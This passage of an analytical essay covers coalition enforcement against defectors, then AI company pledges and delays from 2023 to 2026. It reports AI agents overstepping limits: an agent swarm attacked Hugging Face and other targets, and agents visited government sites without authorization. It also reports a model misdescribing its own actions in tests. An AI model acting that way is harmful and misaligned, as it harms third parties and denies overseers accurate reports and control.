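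A developer could also sign and then cheat. Suppose a punisher can cut the cheater's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. If this reduces the punisher's own speed only from 1 to 0.7, the punisher wins the race. If it reduces the punisher's speed to zero, the cheater still wins, though slowly. Han and colleagues find that cheaters can survive when punishment is this inefficient. They get similar results when an outside institution punishes cheaters, which also means the signers don't have to slow themselves down.

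These results depend on who bears the disaster. In both studies, as in the basic model, an unsafe developer risks only its own earnings, so when the risk is low, it can reasonably be left to decide for itself. If the disaster would harm everyone, the freedom to refuse is a gap in the agreement. Developers in this model usually respond to a refusal by racing too, which would then add to the danger. There would also be less reason to worry about over-regulation.

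### Punishing before the disaster

Players in Fehr and Gächter's experiment could punish a free rider and see the result in the next round. In the stable groups, 89% of punishments aimed at someone who had kept some tokens led that player to contribute more. If a catastrophe leaves no next round, a coalition has to punish a dangerous programme before it does any harm, so members must first agree on what counts as dangerous. The laboratory players didn't need such an agreement because they could see how many tokens each player contributed.

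A small yearly risk makes punishment without a central authority easier in one respect, because members have time to start with warnings and mild penalties, then impose harsher ones if the defector continues. If a defector adds a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year, a coalition that takes three years to stop it has accepted an extra risk of about 0.6%. At 20% a year, the same delay would bring a 49% chance of catastrophe.

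Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), lists such graduated sanctions among the features that long-lasting fisheries, forests and irrigation systems tend to share. Ostrom and her colleagues found no case in the field of people using a grim trigger, the permanent punishment that several of the hopeful models of rival firms and states rely on. Graduated sanctions are more believable because carrying them out doesn't destroy what they protect. But they are too slow if the defector is months away from a decisive advantage, and they may fail if the defector can use the early warnings to stockpile what it needs.

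### A defector stronger than its punishers

The players in Fehr and Gächter's experiment were equals, and they couldn't easily retaliate because they were never told who had punished them. Nikiforakis (2008) let players retaliate in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Good Games*. They did so about a quarter of the time, which made cooperators less willing to punish, and cooperation broke down. Groups earned less than those with no punishment. A powerful state would know which members had sanctioned it and could retaliate against the weakest.

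Size also raises the cost of punishing. In the ten-group example, the other nine have to take away 6% of a defector's income to deter it from adding 0.2% to the yearly risk. The cost to them depends on how big it is and how much it needs them:

| Defector's size | Loss to the defector for each unit the members give up | Cost to each of nine members |
|---|---|---|
| Same as one member | 2 units | 0.3% of income |
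| Same as all nine together | 2 units | 3% |
| Same as all nine together | Half a unit | 12% |

Members might hardly notice a cost of 0.3%, but at 12% each would have a strong reason to exempt its own trade, and every exemption would weaken the sanctions. A coalition can partly protect the members that suffer most by compensating them from a common fund, but this spreads the cost without reducing it.

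Tan proposes that members pay a deposit in advance, which would let weaker members penalise a stronger one if the weaker members control the money. But the most powerful actors have the least need to join on such terms.

### Is a common inspectorate a small central authority?

A fund that fines its own members has more power over them than an inspectorate that only reports what it finds. But it isn't a central authority as long as members can leave and it doesn't bind outsiders. The judges in Fehr's experiment and the fund in Sigmund and colleagues' model show that people can delegate punishment without giving up their other powers.

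The coalition becomes more like a central authority if leaving it causes serious economic harm. Suppose the coalition includes nearly all of the world's economy, and every member must cut off trade with any country that leaves. A small country may then have the legal right to leave but be unable to do so in practice, while a large one can still leave. The coalition could therefore act almost as a central authority over some members while having little power over others.

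The fund also depends on its largest contributors. It can fine a small member that withholds its dues, but if two large powers provide most of the money, either could cripple it by refusing to pay. Spreading the cost more evenly would make it harder for one member to block an investigation, but poorer countries would have to pay more.

Members may keep rules better if they design them themselves. Ostrom describes a field experiment by Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (2000) with Colombian villagers who depended on local forests. In five villages, people played a game about harvesting the forest and could talk between rounds. In another five, the experimenters imposed the limit that was best for the group, with a penalty for exceeding it and a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round. The villagers under the imposed rule took more from the forest than those who had only talked. Weak inspection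 imposed by outsiders may therefore work less well than an agreement with no inspection.

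## What AI companies have done with their promises of restraint, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, AI companies have made promises of restraint that no treaty, common fund or inspectorate enforces. Their record shows how far rivals will hold back when only employees, customers, governments and competitors can make them keep their word.

### The pause letter and the Seoul commitments

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. It also asked that the pause be public and verifiable and include all the key developers, and that governments impose it if the developers didn't agree quickly. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no leading developer paused. Elon Musk,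 who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company, xAI, that July.

The letter proposed a form of conditional restraint, but nobody could check who was complying, and a company that ignored it lost nothing. Distrust may not have been the main problem, though. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the day could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, so safety researchers would have learned little about dangerous AI by studying them. A company that believed this would have refused to pause even if all its rivals had agreed.

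At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework setting out the level at which it would consider a model's risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level.

The companies promised in writing to stop regardless of what rivals did. But each company chose its own thresholds and could change them later, so a company that wanted to continue could revise its framework instead of breaking it. There was also no penalty for breaking the commitments.

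### What the frameworks say about reckless rivals

Anthropic published its first framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023. The company promised to pause training if its models became dangerous before the matching safeguards were ready. It said it might loosen its restrictions, after consulting governments, only in an extreme emergency in which a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was advancing so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

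The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy widened the exception to cover ordinary competitors. If another developer reached a dangerous level of capability, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because doing so would add little to the existing danger. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

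In February 2026 Anthropic changed its main rule, dropping the promise to pause regardless of what rivals did. It argued that if careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. It would still delay development if it had a significant lead and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains an exception for reckless rivals that was not in the first version, from December 2023.

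| Framework | What the company may do if a rival goes ahead without safeguards |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Loosen its restrictions, but only in an extreme emergency |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Lower its safeguards, if it admits the overall risk and presses for regulation |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Continue, unless it has a significant lead |
| OpenAI, 2023 | No exception |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Lower its safeguards, if it confirms what the rival has done, announces the change, adds no meaningful risk and stays more careful than the rival |

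The reasoning behind these exceptions works for one company but not if every company follows it. Suppose nine careful companies each add 0.2 percentage points to the yearly risk of catastrophe and one reckless company adds 5, for a total of 6.8%. If one careful company relaxes its safeguards and adds 0.7 points instead, the total rises only to 7.3%, and that company is still far more careful than the reckless one. But if all nine do the same, the total rises to 11.3%.

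The exceptions don't deter recklessness much either. A company that has already accepted a 5% risk is unlikely to be deterred by another half a percentage point. OpenAI's requirements to confirm a rival's conduct and announce any change are more useful, because they make it harder to use a rumour about a competitor as an excuse for the change. But confirming a rival's conduct requires information that companies mostly lack.

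### How the call to slow down spread

By July 2026, employees of leading AI companies were asking for ways to slow the whole industry. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 of them, warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control it. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

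Because every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need. They did not ask their employers to slow down. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Players in a stag hunt need that kind of assurance, and a public list of names provides some of it, but the companies gave up nothing when their employees signed.

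On September 12 Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei worried that a similar swarm could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months, and thought that an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

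He proposed three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with their governments' help.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it would take whether or not anyone followed. The other two steps depended on other companies or governments acting.

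Rivals responded quickly, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Musk, whose AI company was by then part of SpaceX, endorsed the essay within about an hour. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed 90 minutes later, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind followed that evening. Altman also announced that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

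The chiefs endorsed slowing down, but hadn't agreed on how much or how to measure it. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, their appeals were an attempt to shape regulation in their favour or an election-season stunt.

Altman accepted one specific proposal, embedded evaluators with offices, access badges and company laptops. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that he called them a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) reported that evaluators had begun work at Anthropic by the end of November. This part of the plan does the most to make progress visible, since Fudenberg and Koh found that outside evaluators could help firms sustain pacing by revealing internal progress,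 but rivals benefit only if the evaluators may tell them what they see.

### The White House accord

On September 29 President Donald Trump signed an accord at the White House with six industry leaders: Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Each company agreed to set up robust internal controls, have an independent auditor check whether those controls worked, and create a board committee to review the auditors' reports.

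The accord is voluntary, though it left open the possibility of turning its steps into law later. Trump called it "morally binding" and planned to name about ten people to watch over it. None of the steps limits how fast a company may develop AI.

The administration did not want to slow the industry down. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police. Trump also backed the rapid expansion of data centres, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

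The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some with a government task force in early December, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
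| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene independent directors to check that the company is keeping its promises |

The deadlines make the promises easier to check, because anyone can see on January 1 whether a company has named an auditor. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could hire one on time and still have no audit results a year later. Companies also face no penalty for missing any of the deadlines.

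The accord also gives signatories no clear advantage over companies that stay out. The six signatories do not include Amazon, Microsoft or any Chinese developer. Even if more companies signed, they would not have to change much.

### What the companies delayed

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work in 2026, delaying either the training of new models or their release to customers. Pretraining is the first and usually most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data.

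| Announced | What the company delayed | Reason it gave | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 18 | OpenAI: frontier training | The Hugging Face attack and signs of dangerous hacking ability | Apparently under six weeks |
| Late September | OpenAI: training of its most advanced models | Agents had exceeded their instructions | Until it was confident in additional safeguards |
| September 28 | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model fell short on safety | A successor was public by November |
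| November 30 | Anthropic: pretraining of its next frontier model | More time for security and alignment | At least six weeks |

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI also moved resources to safety as part of the August pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence that the forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's own framework, so the framework seems to have had some influence on what OpenAI did. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again in late September, so some of the training must have restarted by then.

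That second pause came after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had, among other things, visited government websites without authorization. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra a few days later. OpenAI had planned to release it in October. In tests, the model did not always describe its own actions accurately and sometimes went beyond what users had authorized, according to *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级* (吕, 2026), from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

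On the day OpenAI held back its model, as 吕 also notes, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-range model that ran at least 30% faster than its predecessor at the same price. Anthropic added protections against hacking that it had previously reserved for its more powerful models, so the release wasn't necessarily reckless. But OpenAI got no sign that holding back a product would lead its closest rival to do the same.

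OpenAI's delays are also weak evidence that companies will sacrifice their own interests to avoid a shared catastrophe. A model that misreports its actions or ignores its instructions is a bad product, and its failures would have led to lost customers, lawsuits and closer attention from regulators, which are harms that fall mostly on OpenAI itself.

Anthropic's delay comes closer to the restraint a coalition needs. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January and reassigned more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety projects. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic kept selling its existing products. Outsiders can't easily tell a safety delay from an ordinary one, but a company that was merely behind schedule would be less likely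 to reassign so many technical employees.

Anthropic also adopted a trial rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). If each generation took 90 days to develop and the work couldn't start without the newest model, the wait would make each generation take 16% longer. If AI sped up research to 14 days per generation, the same wait would double the time. A fixed delay therefore has the greatest effect when progress is fastest, which is also when other safeguards have the least time to work.

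Altman and Brockman responded the same day with their own proposals. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes the two principles, that the limits would evolve over time and that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond successive levels of capability. Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures and human abilities grew, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Downes thinks this amounts to having no limits, but that would depend on who sets them. If each company can raise its own limit, the proposal has the same weakness as the Seoul commitments, whereas a limit set by an outside body could constrain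 the companies.

### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei both favoured pausing or slowing down if their competitors did too. American antitrust law makes it risky for them to promise each other this, because it restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. A company can generally slow down by itself, including in response to what its rivals do.

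On September 18, six days after company chiefs endorsed Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. They claimed that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Whatever its outcome, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage explicit conditional promises, the kind that would most reassure rivals.

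Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. ABC News reported that Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation before addressing safety. Both positions are reasonable, because a company can hire evaluators or hold back an unsafe model on its own, but may need legal protection to agree with its competitors on a limit on how fast they develop AI. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

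A law that set the same limit for every company would avoid the problem, since companies could obey it without making a deal with each other. In his November essay, Amodei proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and pace development at the frontier. But such a law wouldn't bind Chinese companies.

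### Investors, leadership and China

Investors reward growth more reliably than caution. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* describes the companies as seeing themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI shares fell in the week after their leaders called for a slowdown. OpenAI reduced the pressure from investors for a while by postponing its share sale, but it still has private investors to satisfy.

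Amodei thinks competition can also reward caution. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done this, he says, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". It gives careful companies an advantage over careless ones without any treaty or penalty.

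Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He doesn't think the bargain is good if even the best companies' practices are inadequate. Recruits can also only reward what they can see, such as a published policy or an evaluator with a badge, so the method is less useful against shortcuts inside a secret training run.

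Competition with China limits how long American companies are willing to wait. Berkowitz quotes Amodei's warning that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over authoritarian countries, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. If Chinese developers kept going at full speed, a six-week delay could use up nearly a quarter of a six-month lead, and four such delays would use up almost all of it. The real loss would probably be smaller, because Anthropic can keep improving its existing models while it waits.

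The best Chinese models are some months behind the American ones, and their developers often release the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone can then copy and run the model, and nobody can withdraw it. American restraint therefore delays the most capable systems but can't stop slightly weaker ones from spreading. Open releases also make access to the best models less useful as a reward for cautious countries, since those countries can get a nearly equivalent model for free.

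Amodei would keep restrictions on chip exports to China while seeking agreements with its government. He thinks the two sides could most easily agree to ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on self-improvement harder still. Amodei says the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. The hotline could help each side avoid misreading an accident, but it doesn't commit either to slow down.

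### Judging the first three months

From September to early December 2026, companies sometimes delayed important work without a law requiring it. This is evidence against the most pessimistic view, that competition makes any voluntary delay impossible. But the delays were short, two companies accounted for all the prominent ones, and neither company made its delay depend on the other's. Researchers therefore can't yet tell whether restraint by one company causes restraint by another. Companies were quickest to imitate each other in making endorsements and using evaluators, which require them to give up much less than a long delay does.

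The absence of a catastrophe also does not show that the companies were careful enough. At a yearly risk of 0.2%, the chance of a catastrophe in any three months is about 0.05%. Even at 10% a year it is only 2.6%, so three months without a catastrophe are likely whether the industry is cautious or reckless. Smaller incidents are more informative because they are more common, but the recorded number also depends on how hard companies look for them and how many they disclose.

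Anthropic could face the harder test in January, when its six weeks run out. If the security work is unfinished and a rival has just released a better model, Anthropic will have to choose between waiting longer and keeping up. Under its February 2026 policy, it would no longer be bound by its promise to delay if it lost its lead.
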